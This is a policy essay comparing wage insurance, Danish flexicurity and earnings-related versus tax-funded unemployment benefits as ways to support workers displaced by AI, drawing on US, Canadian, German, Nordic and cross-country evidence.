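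For the standard worker, returning one quarter sooner would be worth $10,500 in wages, slightly more than the capped payment itself.

Hyman and colleagues found that wage insurance got people back to work sooner, but they found no sign that it helped them leave declining industries and learn a new trade on the job, as supporters had hoped. About 63% of workers had changed industry within three years whether or not they were eligible, and eligibility made no measurable difference to how often they moved county or changed employer. It also did not lead them to smaller or younger firms, or to lower pay in the new job. These findings are reassuring about job quality but disappointing for a shock in which whole occupations shrink.

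### Did it pay for itself?

Hyman and colleagues estimated that the scheme cost the government an average of about $2,970 in payments and $149 in administration per eligible worker, including those who received nothing. They estimated that the government gained $10,818 per eligible worker from higher income tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits, for a net gain of about $7,700.

Slightly over half of the savings came from unemployment benefits, and those savings would be hard to repeat. TAA workers in training could draw benefits for up to three years, so each extra quarter they worked saved the government a quarter of benefits. Most American workers can draw them for only 26 weeks. If wage insurance got such a worker into a job after six months instead of nine, it would save the government nothing on benefits, because the benefits would already have run out. Extra tax would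 still bring in around $5,000 per eligible worker, more than the cost of about $3,100. But if the true earnings gain was nearer $10,000 than $18,260, the extra tax would be less than $3,000 and the scheme would run at a small loss. It would still be cheap for the help it gave, but a finance ministry should not count on a profit.

Part of the early employment gap may exist because younger workers were training instead of working. Under TAA they could keep extended benefits only while they trained, and people in a classroom do not count as employed. When Hyman and colleagues simulated their model with benefits lasting 26 weeks instead of two and a half years, the effect of wage insurance on time out of work shrank by at most 6.7%. This suggests that the length of benefits matters little, but the simulation cannot show how much of the gap came from training.

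An earlier study by three of the same researchers points to smaller effects. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) followed 2,030 workers in Virginia. About 30% of those laid off between 50 and 54 received wage insurance. For the first three years, this older group was more likely to have a job than people laid off between 45 and 49, most of whom took training. After that, the older group's earnings were the same or slightly lower. According to the 2024 paper, the results differ because employment and earnings fall with age anyway, so comparing two broad age bands hides a jump at 50. The 2024 paper has the better design, but the evidence that wage insurance gets people back to work faster is still stronger than the evidence that it raises their pay for years afterwards.

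### Why Canada and Germany got less from it

In the 1990s, Canada's Earnings Supplement Project offered a more generous version to randomly selected displaced workers in five cities. It covered 75% of the gap for two years, but only for people who found a full-time job within 26 weeks. SRDC, which ran the trial, reports in *Lessons Learned from the Earnings Supplement Project* that the offer raised full-time re-employment during those six months by 4.4 percentage points. But fifteen months after the trial began, workers with the offer earned 4.6% less on average than those without it, perhaps because a few had taken lower-paid jobs than they otherwise would have. The project had almost no effect on unemployment benefits, so it did not produce the savings that Hyman and colleagues found in the United States.

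Germany introduced its scheme, the Entgeltsicherung, in 2003 as part of the Hartz labour market reforms. Brussig, Bernhard and colleagues report in *Zielstellung, Förderstrukturen und Effekte der "Entgeltsicherung"* that it was open to people over 50 who took a much lower-paid job to end or avoid unemployment. It covered 50% of the pay gap in the first year and 30% in the second. For a gap like the standard worker's, that would come to $14,400.

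Few Germans used the scheme. Van den Berg, Homrighausen and Stephan (2016), in *Randomizing information on a targeted wage support program for older workers*, sent brochures about it to randomly chosen unemployed men who qualified. Awareness rose by 20 percentage points and more men took it up, but they found no positive effects for those aged 50 to 54. Hyman and colleagues note that take-up increased only slightly, which left the estimates of the scheme's effect on employment very imprecise.

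| Scheme | Share of gap covered | Who qualified | Main hurdle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 1990s trial | 75% for two years | Displaced workers in five cities | Full-time job within 26 weeks | Small rise in full-time work, lower average earnings after 15 months |
| Germany, from 2003 | 50%, then 30% | Over 50 | Approval before starting the job | Low take-up, no clear effect |
| United States, from 2009 | 50% for two years | 50 and over, job lost to trade | Approved petition, new pay under $50,000 | Faster return to work, higher earnings |

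The hurdles explain much of the difference. The standard worker, out of work for 39 weeks, would have missed the Canadian deadline by three months and received nothing. In Canada's follow-up survey, the main obstacle was finding suitable full-time work before the deadline. Under the American scheme, more than 30% of eligible workers who found a job took longer than 26 weeks. Germany's rule excluded people who learned about the scheme only after accepting an offer. Earlier German research also found that job centres did little to promote the scheme and that approval was hard to get for jobs outside collective agreements.

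The United States had made the same mistake with its 2002 pilot, which had a 26-week deadline and few participants. Only about 53% of surveyed workers who were eligible under the rules at the time knew that wage insurance existed. Congress dropped the deadline in the 2009 version, and take-up rose markedly. A new scheme should therefore have no deadline, and its administrators should tell workers about the payment when they first claim unemployment benefits, because it cannot affect how workers search for jobs if they don't know about it.

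Most countries could still see results closer to the weak ones in Canada and Germany. The Canadian study was a randomised trial, though a small one. The American study covered many more workers, who faced fewer barriers to participation, so it is the better guide to a scheme with simple rules. However, it covered only one programme, in the years after a deep recession.

### Current proposals

Robert Litan, an economist at the Brookings Institution, first proposed wage insurance with colleagues in the 1980s, in response to worries about trade. *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring* (Brainard, Warren and Litan 2005) revived the idea when companies began moving white-collar work abroad. *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan 2026) presents a version, with cost estimates, for workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

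The cost of wage insurance depends mainly on its cap and on how many people take a pay cut. Suppose all 11 million workers who McKinsey thinks may have to change jobs took the standard worker's cut. At TAA's cap of $10,000 each, the bill would be $110 billion, or $11 billion a year if the moves took ten years and $55 billion a year if they took two years. Without the cap, two full years of payments would cost $198 billion. The actual bill would be smaller because many people would not qualify. In the sample Hyman and colleagues studied, 32% of re-employed workers under 50 found a job that paid more than their old one or more than the scheme's limit. The estimate also leaves out any savings on unemployment benefits and any extra tax revenue.

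The *AI Disruption Plan* from Third Way, a centre-left think tank, proposes federal wage insurance for workers above a certain age, alongside an overhaul of training. A minimum age keeps costs down and fits the American evidence, but it would exclude most of the people in their thirties and forties who might lose office jobs to AI.

In *Resilient by Design*, Ioana Marinescu, who co-wrote the French study of job search, outlines an AI Adjustment Insurance that would give workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. It would support people before and after they find a new job, but officials would have to establish that AI caused the job loss. If joblessness were widespread and lasting, Marinescu would emphasize an income guarantee and put less effort into pushing people into work.

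Evidence is most lacking on younger workers who lost their jobs for reasons other than foreign competition, and the RAISE US trials in four states could supply it.

### What could go wrong on a larger scale

All the evidence from TAA is about people close to 50. Hyman and colleagues found similar effects for men and women, across education levels, and in places with high and low unemployment, so the result does not seem to depend on one kind of worker or town. It may not hold for younger workers, though, because a 30-year-old has decades to benefit from learning a new occupation. The payment might give that person time to start at the bottom of a growing field, or it might reward taking the first low-paid job available when retraining would have served them better.

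The scheme was also tiny, with fewer than 0.3% of new unemployment claimants eligible. Employers did not know who they were, so they had no reason to change the wages they offered. Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024), a post by the same researchers on the New York Fed's blog, warns that employers might offer less under a larger scheme. If an employer cut the standard worker's offer from $42,000 to $40,000, wage insurance would make up $1,000 of the difference. The worker would lose only $1,000 and might well accept, while the employer saved $2,000. The risk is greater in a concentrated shock, because employers would know that nearly every former claims clerk who applied qualified for the payment.

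People could also return to work more slowly when many lose their jobs at once. If ten bookkeepers compete for two jobs, wage insurance may affect who is hired without creating a third job. Some employers might create more jobs if workers accept lower pay, but part of the public money would then go toward reducing those employers' wage bills.

The payments can also look unfair. If two colleagues do the same job for $42,000, an uncapped scheme would pay another $29,000 a year to the one who used to earn $100,000 and nothing to the one who has never earned more than $42,000. Supporters can reply that insurance replaces what a person has lost, and that unemployment benefits also rise with the old wage. A cap narrows the gap between the colleagues, but it also cuts the help for people with the largest losses.

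The most serious limitation of wage insurance is that it pays nothing to people who do not find work. In Hyman and colleagues' study, about one in five of the workers just under 50 had no new job in the four years after their layoff, and eligibility did not reduce that share. The payment brought forward the return of people who would have found work anyway. Wage insurance also does nothing for new graduates, who have no old wage to insure. A commentary published on The Sling, a website about economics and competition policy, criticises The Economist's call in May 2026 for public wage insurance and argues that displaced workers need replacement jobs as well as money. That objection is hard to answer if there is a permanent shortage of jobs. If jobs instead shift permanently between occupations, there are vacancies, but many displaced workers need training or help with the search before an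 employer will hire them.

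## The case for flexicurity

Flexicurity aims to give displaced workers the time, training and job-search help they need to change occupations. Denmark is the usual example and has combined all three parts of the model since the 1990s.

### How the triangle fits together

*Flexicurity*, by the Danish labour market agency STAR, describes a "golden triangle" of high mobility between jobs, income security and active labour market policy. Each element corrects a problem that another creates.

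When firms can dismiss workers cheaply, hiring is less risky, so they hire more readily and unemployed people find more openings. But easy dismissal shifts the risk to workers, and unions would fight it if losing a job meant losing a home. Generous unemployment benefits make that risk tolerable, but people receiving them can afford to turn down work, so Denmark requires claimants to search for jobs, meet advisers and take part in training or subsidised work. These requirements achieve little unless firms are hiring, which easy dismissal encourages.

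The United States has easy dismissal without the other parts of flexicurity, and firms there responded to the slump after 2008 much as Danish firms did. According to Torben Andersen's *A flexicurity labor market during recession*, published by IZA World of Labor, job cuts made up 84% to 85% of the fall in labour input in both countries between 2008 and 2013. The share was 53% in France and 58% in Italy, where firms cut hours more. Experts disagree about how lax the Danish dismissal rules are. An OECD index put protection for regular workers at about average, while a survey of business leaders placed Denmark among the most flexible countries.

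### What the benefit pays

Unemployment insurance in Denmark is voluntary, and workers get it by joining one of about twenty private associations called a-kasser. According to Life in Denmark's *Unemployment benefits*, the official guide for foreign residents, workers qualify for benefits after a year of membership if they have earned a minimum income over the past three years. The benefit is 90% of previous pay, up to a cap, for two years within a three-year period. Each hour of work during that time earns two more hours of benefit.

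The unemployment benefit cap for a full-time member in 2026 is DKK 22,041 a month, according to the Employment Ministry's list of rates (Beskæftigelsesministeriet, *Vejledning om satser mv. på arbejdsløshedsforsikringens område 2026*, 2025). Long-standing members with steady earnings can get up to DKK 26,198 for the first three months. Under the rules in Lovtidende, the official gazette, the 90% rate applies to pay after the 8% labour market contribution on wages, so it comes to about 83% of gross pay.

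The table converts these amounts at an assumed 6.5 kroner to the dollar and assumes that everyone who earns enough for the higher rate also meets its other conditions.

| Old salary | Weekly benefit, first three months | Share of old wage | Weekly benefit afterwards | Share of old wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $637 | 83% | $637 | 83% |
| $60,000 | $930 | 81% | $783 | 68% |
| $100,000 | $930 | 48% | $783 | 41% |
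| $150,000 | $930 | 32% | $783 | 27% |

The Danish benefit reaches its cap at a salary of about $49,000, which is less than most full-time Danes earn, so it is close to a flat payment for well-paid office workers. For them, the weekly benefit is no more generous than under Senator Wyden's bill, which would pay a worker who earned $100,000 49% of the old wage.

The main difference between the Danish and American systems is how long benefits last. Over nine months without work, the standard worker would receive about $32,400 from the Danish system, or 72% of lost wages. The American system would pay half of the worker's wages for 26 weeks, a total of $15,000. After nine months, the Danish worker would still have 15 months of benefits left.

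Denmark also covers new graduates, whom American unemployment insurance does not cover. They can claim from one month after finishing their studies, for up to a year, if they join a fund within two weeks of graduating and meet a language or work requirement. A graduate without children gets DKK 15,759 a month at first, or about $2,400. After three months the rate drops to about $1,700 for those under 30. If employers respond to AI mainly by not hiring, covering new graduates may matter more than the replacement rate.

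### Who pays for it

Members, employers and taxpayers share the cost of unemployment insurance. Akademikernes A-kasse, a fund for university graduates, charges DKK 517 a month in 2026, of which DKK 407 goes to the state as the unemployment insurance contribution and about DKK 100 pays for administration. Employers pay DKK 1,017 for each of the first days of unemployment after a layoff. General taxation covers much of the rest. In its *Report on the financing of unemployment benefits for insured unemployed people* (2014), the national audit office, Rigsrevisionen, also described a system in which municipalities shared the cost of benefits.

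A cashier and a lawyer pay the same contribution. One month of benefits at the cap equals four and a half years of a member's contributions. If AI put many members out of work at once, taxpayers would bear nearly all of the extra cost.

Another weakness of voluntary membership is that people can leave. In *Gør dagpengeforsikringen billigere* (2026), an opinion piece in the Danish business daily Børsen, the chair of the fund Krifa writes that the insured share of the workforce fell from just over 81% in 2010 to just under 71% in 2024. The figures are Krifa's own, and a fund has an interest in cheaper insurance. If they are right, nearly three in ten Danish workers would have only the lower, means-tested cash benefit to fall back on. They also can't wait to join until their employer starts replacing people with software, because they must be members for a year before they can claim.

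### What claimants have to do

Like Wyden's 75% rule, the Danish benefit would give the standard worker a strong reason to stay unemployed. The new job pays $808 a week, which is less than the $930 benefit for the first three months and only $25 more than the $783 benefit after that. Denmark makes activation compulsory for this reason.

Claimants must register with the job service on the first day, file an approved CV within two weeks and be able to start work at a day's notice. They agree on search requirements with their fund and record their applications in an online log. If the fund doubts that a claimant is searching seriously, it can ask for copies of every application. Caseworkers can also assign claimants to work placements or courses.

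These rules may make people more employable through courses and placements, and the prospect of compulsory activity may lead them to find a job sooner. In *The “Danish model”*, the political scientist Flemming Larsen calls these qualification and motivation effects and shows that governments have shifted the balance between them. The 1994 reform put large sums into individual plans and upskilling. From the late 1990s, and more sharply after 2002, governments cut courses and relied more on pressure to take a job. Pressure alone might lead the standard worker to take the $42,000 job after three months instead of nine, but it would not make that job any better.

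### Sweden's version

In Sweden, unions and employers run much of this. Under collective agreements, employers pay a small percentage of payroll into job security councils, which employers' associations and unions govern jointly. The council for private-sector office staff dates from the 1970s and the one for manual workers from 2004. When a firm announces layoffs, a council adviser can start helping people during their notice period, before they lose any income.

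Since 2022 Sweden has also paid people to study in mid-career. People who have worked for roughly eight years can study full time for up to 44 weeks on 80% of their pay, up to a ceiling, and the councils top up the grant for many higher earners. Applicants do not have to lose their job first, so an accountant who is getting less work can retrain before being laid off. The study support was part of a bargain in which unions accepted looser dismissal rules. At first the agency received more applications than it could handle, and many people waited months for an answer. A scheme responding to rapid job losses would face the same problem on a larger scale.

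### Seven countries, one method

The best evidence that Nordic workers recover better from displacement comes from *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues, 2023), which applies one method to linked employer and employee records from seven countries. National studies of job loss use different definitions, so comparing them can give absurd results. For example, two of them together imply that Italians lose less from displacement than Danes.

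They selected workers aged 50 or under, with at least three years in their job, who left a workplace of 50 or more people in a year when it lost at least 30% of its staff. They excluded anyone their old employer rehired within five years. They then matched each displaced worker with someone of the same sex and industry, with similar pay, age and length of service, who did not lose a job in this way. The table shows how far displaced workers fell behind their matches.

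| Country | Earnings, one year later | Earnings, five years later | Chance of having a job, five years later | Daily wage of those in work, five years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | −18% | −12% | −4 points | −4% |
| Sweden | −20% | −11% | −4 points | −8% |
| France | −20% | −12% | −6 points | −7% |
| Austria | −39% | −22% | −9 points | −12% |
| Portugal | −35% | −24% | −17 points | −5% |
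| Italy | −40% | −28% | −18 points | −7% |
| Spain | −46% | −33% | −16 points | −17% |

Bertheau and colleagues describe the losses in Italy, Spain and Portugal as three times those in Denmark and Sweden, but five years after the layoff the ratio is between two and three.

Most of the gap comes from whether people find work again. Among workers displaced in 2010, only about a fifth of the Danes, Swedes and French had no new job the year after. The share was 30% to 40% in Italy and Spain, and higher in Portugal. In these three southern countries, 15% to 25% had still not returned to work five years later. Wages among people with jobs differ less, and the differences don't consistently follow a north-south pattern. For example, Portuguese workers who found a job took a smaller pay cut than Swedish ones.

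The standard worker's 30% pay cut looks much closer to the Spanish losses than the Danish ones. The average Danish loss of 4% would be $2,400 a year on a $60,000 salary, leaving little need for wage insurance. But these averages include many factory workers who moved to similar work at another firm. Danish losses could be much larger if AI reduced an occupation's value to every employer.

Bertheau and colleagues also calculated how much of the wage loss came from moving to an employer that pays everyone less. In Denmark it was 44%, in Spain 35% and in Portugal all of it. Retraining cannot easily recover this part of the loss, because it depends on which firm the worker joined rather than on the worker's skills.

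The study does not show that flexicurity caused the Nordic results. The countries with the smallest losses have generous welfare states, but they also differ from southern Europe in many other ways. Timing may also play a part, since the Spanish data begin in 2007, just before a deep slump, while the Danish data go back to 1983. France fits the case for flexicurity least well, because displaced French workers did about as well as Danes despite stricter dismissal rules. Sweden also protects jobs more strictly than Denmark. Easy dismissal is therefore probably not what helped displaced workers in these three countries.

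Evidence from within Denmark is a little more favourable. *Flexicurity and the Economic Crisis 2008‑2009*, an OECD working paper, used linked records covering about three decades and found that the income losses of displaced Danes had shrunk over time, mainly because they returned to work faster. Denmark expanded activation and shortened the duration of benefits over the same period. But unemployment was also falling for much of that time, and people find jobs faster in a good labour market whatever the rules.

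### Denmark after 2008

During the financial crisis, Denmark's output fell by 5% or more between 2008 and 2009. Its unemployment rate rose by 4 percentage points by 2010, nearly twice the average rise in the OECD, as one would expect where employers can easily dismiss workers. Andersen examines whether the people who lost their jobs then stayed unemployed.

By 2013 people were moving into jobs at the same rate as before the mid-2000s boom, and the chance of leaving unemployment was near its level in 2004, which forecasters regard as a normal year. Spells of under three months made up close to 40% of all unemployment, and long-term and youth unemployment stayed fairly low. Unemployment was spread across many people for a short time instead of falling on a few for years, which Andersen compares to work-sharing.

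Andersen credits active labour market policy and healthy public finances. Denmark's public budget is more sensitive to the economy than any other in the OECD, but the government could afford the slump because its finances were sound when the crisis began.

This is strong evidence that flexicurity can cope with a cyclical shock. It is weaker evidence about AI, because demand for bookkeepers and salespeople fell after 2008 but their occupations survived. Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had not affected Danish earnings by the end of 2024, but this doesn't show whether flexicurity could absorb rapid job losses from AI, because there was no wave of displacement to test it.

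### Does retraining work?

In Andersen's summary of Danish research, the help that works best comes early and concentrates on job search. The research does not support sending everybody on a course, because classroom training is expensive and people search less for work while they attend (the "locking-in effect"). Denmark therefore moved from classroom courses towards cheaper training in firms. Programmes that start late have small effects or none, especially for people already on the margins of the labour market.

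These results concern unemployed people in general, not those whose occupation is disappearing. The locking-in effect matters most when there are jobs the person could already do. A displaced bookkeeper gains little from extra months of searching for bookkeeping work, so she gives up less by taking a course. The course still has to lead to a job that exists, and growing fields often require a credential that a short placement in a firm does not provide. It is also unclear whether American retraining programmes, whose results have been mixed, lead to such jobs.

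Denmark also supports longer retraining for some of these workers. Unemployed people on certain vocational courses receive 110% of the normal maximum benefit, or DKK 24,245 a month, slightly more than the standard worker would earn in the $42,000 job (about DKK 22,750). The worker could therefore train for a trade for a year or more without having less income than in that job, although at 45 they would have fewer years to benefit from the new qualification.

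### Vacancies and cost

Activation works only if there are vacancies to fill, but Andersen argues that critics focus too much on the total number of jobs and too little on turnover. Suppose an economy has a million jobs and 20% of them change hands each year. Even if 20,000 jobs disappear, there are still about 180,000 openings. If only 5% change hands, there are 30,000. High turnover gives displaced workers a chance of finding work even when total employment is falling.

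The argument holds less well when job losses are concentrated in a few occupations. Firms that need fewer clerks will not replace those who leave, so turnover within the occupation creates no openings. The openings are in other fields, such as nursing or electrical work, which displaced clerks cannot enter without training. In a permanent shortage of jobs, turnover could still spread unemployment more evenly but would not reduce it. Sweden's programmes ran into this limit in the Nordic crisis of the early 1990s.

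The Danish model is also expensive. If all 11 million Americans in the McKinsey estimate lost their jobs, spent nine months unemployed and received what Denmark would pay the standard worker, benefits would cost about $357 billion. Giving the same workers half pay for 26 weeks would cost $165 billion. The Danish benefits would cost nearly $180 billion a year if spread over two years, and about $36 billion a year if spread over ten.

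Activation comes on top of that. Denmark spent DKK 12.7 billion on it in 2019, according to STAR, which is roughly $340 for each resident. The same spending per head in the United States would come to about $115 billion a year. (The Danish figure includes help for people on other benefits, so a programme for displaced workers alone would cost less.)

### A bargain that took a century to build

Other countries cannot copy the triangle quickly. Larsen dates the flexible labour market to 1899, the modern unemployment insurance system to 1969–70 and the active policies to the 1990s. Danish workers accepted easy dismissal long before the benefits were generous, but today's bargain depends on workers trusting that the state will support them if they lose their jobs. A government that loosened dismissal rules now and promised better benefits later would be asking workers to take the risk first,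 and they would be foolish to agree if AI is about to cause a wave of layoffs. The order of reforms matters less in the United States, where dismissal is already easy and reform would mean adding the benefits and active policies.

Danish governments have also weakened their side of the bargain several times by shortening unemployment benefits. Until the 1994 reform, benefits could in practice last indefinitely. The reform limited them to seven years plus two, and by the end of the 1990s the limit was four years. In 2010 parliament cut it to two years, effective from 2012. It made this cut just after unemployment had risen by 4 percentage points, when members had most reason to value the insurance.

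The cut makes no difference to the standard worker, because nine months is well inside the limit. It would matter to a displaced worker who needed a two-year course and had already spent six months searching. Some economists would defend the shorter limit, given the French evidence that people search harder as their benefits run out. Displaced Danes also returned to work faster while the limit was falling from indefinite to four years.

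### The 2025 reform

Most recently, in April 2025, the government and four other parties agreed to cut spending on activation itself by DKK 2.7 billion a year, according to Beskæftigelsesministeriet's *Aftale om reform af beskæftigelsesindsatsen* (2025). KL, the association of Danish municipalities, says this is about a quarter of that spending.

The government had reasons to cut spending on activation. Denmark was among the world's highest spenders on it even though few people were unemployed, and a growing share of the money went on running the job centres. Claimants attended more than 2.4 million meetings a year, and caseworkers spent as long documenting them as holding them. The reform removes about half a million meetings and lets municipalities organise the service as they choose, without a separate job centre. It also gives them a clear legal basis for using AI in casework.

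The new rules require at least four meetings and one activation measure in the first six months, and caseworkers can exempt one in four of the people closest to finding work. In Børsen's *Færre krav til kommunerne må ikke gå ud over de ledige* (2026), Erik Bjørsted, chief economist of the metalworkers' union Dansk Metal, points out that claimants now have to meet the municipality only twice in those six months. He accepts that some people need fewer meetings but warns that others could lose their foothold in the labour market.

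The effect on training is mixed. Parliament abolished a retraining fund for the unemployed, which saves DKK 40 million a year, and a scheme that let unemployed people fill in for employees who were away on courses. Cabi's timeline of the reform, *Tidslinje*, also lists a cap on municipal spending on mentors and some kinds of upskilling. But the agreement extends the list of courses that pay the 110% benefit to cover 35% of vocational education. This costs only about DKK 20 million a year, so it will reach few people unless a later government adds money.

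The last part of the reform takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the system has not yet operated under the new rules during high unemployment. The number of unemployed people rose by just 100 in September 2026, according to Jobindsats' *Stigning i ledigheden på 100 fuldtidspersoner i september 2026* (2026). Larsen lists the effect of a downturn on employment policy among the main concerns about the model. If unemployment doubled and the smaller budget did not grow, spending per unemployed person would fall to less than 40% of its old level.

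The Danish government's programme calls for a "massive" investment in AI to free at least 30,000 full-time posts' worth of public-sector work (Sanganee, 2026, *30.000 årsværk*). Some of those hours may go to other public services instead of ending in layoffs. Any staff who did lose their jobs would be looking for office work at about the same time, and would turn for help to a municipal service that had just lost a quarter of its budget.

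## The case for earned benefits and the case for tax-funded ones

Denmark funds unemployment insurance from both members' contributions and general taxation. Germany is closer to a pure contribution-based system and Australia to a pure tax-funded one, with Denmark and the United States in between.

| | Germany | United States | Denmark | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Workers and employers, half each, as a share of wages | Employers, through a payroll tax | Members, employers and taxpayers | Taxpayers |
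| Who qualifies | People with 12 months of contributions in the past 30 | People with enough recent earnings | Fund members of a year or more with enough earnings, and new graduates | Residents with low income and few assets |
| How the benefit is set | 60% of take-home pay (67% for parents) | About half of gross pay, up to a state cap | 90% of pay after the labour market contribution, up to a low cap | Flat rate, minus part of any other income |
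| How long it lasts | Usually up to 12 months | Up to 26 weeks in most states | Two years | No limit |
| Who runs it | A federal agency whose board includes unions and employers | State agencies | Private associations, under state rules | A government agency |

German workers and their employers each pay 1.3% of wages for unemployment insurance, up to a ceiling of about €101,000 a year. On the standard worker's $60,000 salary, that is $780 from each. A member of a Danish unemployment fund pays roughly $950 a year whatever their salary. American employers pay a higher rate after layoffs, a rule known as experience rating. Australia has no separate charge and funds unemployment benefits from its general budget.

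If the standard worker takes home two-thirds of the old salary, the German benefit would be $2,000 a month, tax-free, or $18,000 over nine months without work. JobSeeker, the Australian payment, is roughly A$400 a week for a single person, about a fifth of the average full-time wage. At A$1.50 to the US dollar, that is about $10,000 over the same nine months. A single person with more than about A$11,500 in the bank would get less, because they wait up to 13 weeks for the first payment. A partner's salary can reduce the payment to nothing.

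How much more Germany pays than Australia depends on the worker's old wage. A manager who earned $100,000 and took home 60% of it would get $27,000 over nine months in Germany and $10,000 in Australia. A cashier who earned $30,000 and took home three-quarters of it would get about $10,000 in either country. After a year, the cashier might be better off in Australia, where the payment continues. By then, most unemployed Germans under 50 would have moved to the tax-funded minimum income, which pays a single person €563 a month plus rent and, like JobSeeker, takes account of savings and a partner's pay.

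How a country funds unemployment benefits does not determine how it calculates them. Britain collects National Insurance contributions on wages but pays the newly unemployed a flat benefit of less than £100 a week for six months, while Denmark uses a good deal of tax money to pay a benefit that rises with past earnings up to a cap. Some arguments for "earned" benefits are therefore arguments for tying benefits to past pay, which a tax-funded system could also do.

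### Middle earners and the separate fund

People take on mortgages and car loans that fit their salaries. A flat benefit designed to keep the poorest out of hardship covers little of what a household earning $60,000 or $100,000 has committed to pay. If AI mainly displaces office professionals, the German formula would replace much more of their lost income and sustain more of their spending. The formula matters much less if the losses fall mainly on low-paid workers, as the cashier's case shows.

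A time limit also weakens protection for workers who have to change occupation. Germany softens this effect by deducting only one day of entitlement for every two days on an approved training course. The standard worker could therefore retrain for a year and use up six months of benefit.

The second argument for contributions is that they go into a separate fund, so a finance minister looking for savings gains little by cutting the benefits they pay for. American federal law, for example, forbids states to spend the money in their unemployment trust funds on anything except benefits. But a state can still cut benefits in order to charge employers less, as Florida and North Carolina did when they limited them to 12 weeks.

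A third argument is that people who have paid for a benefit feel entitled to it. President Franklin Roosevelt made the classic case in 1941, when the adviser Luther Gulick suggested that financing Social Security from payroll taxes had been a mistake. According to Financial History (2025), Roosevelt conceded the economics but said that the taxes were "politics all the way through". He said workers' contributions gave them a legal, moral and political right to their benefits, so that "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program". According to the Social Security Administration's *Luther Gulick Memorandum re*, the remark became public only in 1958, in a book by the historian Arthur Schlesinger. It is usually quoted about pensions, but the wording in the National Archives' *Congress and the New Deal* also covers unemployment benefits.

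People can feel they own their benefits even when what they get isn't closely linked to what they paid. The first generation of American pensioners received far more than they had contributed, and later generations will probably receive less. But the link between contributions and benefits can still limit reform. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Social Security and the Vanishing Paycheck* describes the dilemma over the salary ceiling, $184,500 in 2026, above which Americans pay no Social Security tax. If Congress taxed higher salaries and raised those people's pensions to match, the fund would lose much of the gain. If it didn't raise their pensions, the programme would look less like something people had bought.

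Germany's experience partly supports Roosevelt's argument. Its Hartz reforms replaced a tax-funded benefit that had paid the long-term unemployed a share of their old wage with the flat minimum income. They also cut the maximum duration of the contribution-based benefit for the oldest workers from 32 months to 18, but the government raised it to 24 in 2008. Contributions therefore did not prevent cuts, but the government partly reversed the cut to the contribution-based benefit and did not restore the tax-funded one.

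### Do earnings-related benefits help the poor more?

In *The Paradox of Redistribution and Strategies of Equality* (1998), the Swedish sociologists Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme disputed the intuitive view that a government wanting to reduce inequality should give its money to the poor. They argued that the amount a welfare state redistributes depends on the size of its budget as well as on how narrowly it targets the money, and that narrow targeting shrinks the budget.

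Suppose one country spends 5% of national income on benefits and gives 40% of the money to the poorest fifth of its people. Another spends 15% and gives the poorest fifth a proportionate 20%. The first transfers 2% of national income to its poorest citizens, and the second transfers 3%. In Korpi and Palme's account, the second country can sustain the larger budget because middle earners get worthwhile benefits from it. Where public benefits are flat or only for the poor, better-off people buy private insurance and become less willing to pay for everyone else's.

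In "The Paradox of Redistribution and Strategies of Equality" (1998), Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme compared pensions and sickness insurance in 18 rich countries, and household incomes in the 11 for which they had data, mostly from the mid-1980s. Finland, Norway and Sweden, which paid everybody a basic benefit and added earnings-related benefits on top, had less poverty and inequality than countries with flat systems or, like Australia, targeted ones.

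Later research has weakened the finding. Lane Kenworthy repeated the comparison for more recent years in *Progress for the Poor* (2011) and found that the association had faded. Denmark, for example, had moved towards more targeted benefits and still redistributed a great deal. In *The Paradox of Redistribution Revisited* (2013), Ive Marx, Lina Salanauskaite and Gerlinde Verbist tested the relationship with many combinations of countries, data sources and statistical methods, and found it very weak. If anything, the countries that targeted more also redistributed more, especially when they spent heavily.

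Part of the dispute is about measurement. The usual statistic is the share of benefit money that goes to people with low incomes before benefits. By that measure, a Swedish pension that everyone receives looks highly targeted, because most pensioners have no wages. *The Case for Welfare State Universalism* (Olivier Jacques and Alain Noël, 2018) instead used the share of each country's social spending that was means-tested or private, and found that universal systems redistributed more.

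The original argument was always weaker for unemployment benefits. Korpi and Palme studied pensions and sick pay, which people can buy privately. Private unemployment insurance is rare, so middle earners who dislike a stingy public benefit often have no alternative. Sweden is an exception, because many unions there include top-up income insurance in their membership, which is the kind of exit Korpi and Palme had in mind. The case for tying unemployment benefits to past pay is therefore safer if it rests on how well they protect displaced workers, with any gain in equality as a bonus.

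### Unions as insurers

Contributors could also have more say in running the fund. In 1901 the Belgian city of Ghent began subsidising unemployment funds run by local unions, and by the middle of the century about ten European countries had copied it. Most replaced it with compulsory state insurance around the time of the Second World War. Denmark, Sweden and Finland kept versions of it, and Belgium kept part of it.

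The political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez wants to bring a version to the United States. *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez 2026) starts from the drop in union membership from about a third of American workers in the 1950s to about a tenth. Workers who lost their jobs would choose between the state's fund and a "worker choice fund" run by a government-certified union or similar organisation. The chosen fund would pay their benefits, match them with vacancies and arrange retraining. It would also help people who feared displacement and wanted to retrain beforehand.

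Payroll contributions from employers and workers, along with federal subsidies, would finance the funds. The state would transfer enough money to a union fund to cover benefits for each person who chose it, and the fund could charge more for extra services. The fuller version, PERI's *Solidarity Insurance*, adds national benefit standards and a supplement for people displaced by AI, with the supplement funded by taxes on AI platforms. *Fund Worker-Led Benefits and Training Providers*, from the conservative think tank American Compass, would also let voluntary, non-political workers' organisations administer unemployment insurance.

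Hertel-Fernandez's plan avoids the worst flaw of the Ghent model, voluntary membership, because everyone would belong to some fund. People's Policy Project's *Is the Ghent Unemployment System a Good Idea?* (2023) argues that union funds have the problems of any voluntary insurance, and that the Nordic states now set most of the rules and provide a basic allowance for people outside the funds. Jacobin's *As We Fight for a Bigger Welfare State* (2023) advises the American left to avoid the Ghent system. Under Hertel-Fernandez's plan, a fund whose members all worked in one shrinking occupation would not go bankrupt, because the state would cover their benefits.

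But if the state fund pays the same benefit, workers have less reason to join a union. They might still join, judging by Belgium, where unemployed people can collect their state benefits through a union or a public office. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, a history of Belgian and Dutch unions, finds that this arrangement continued to boost membership significantly.

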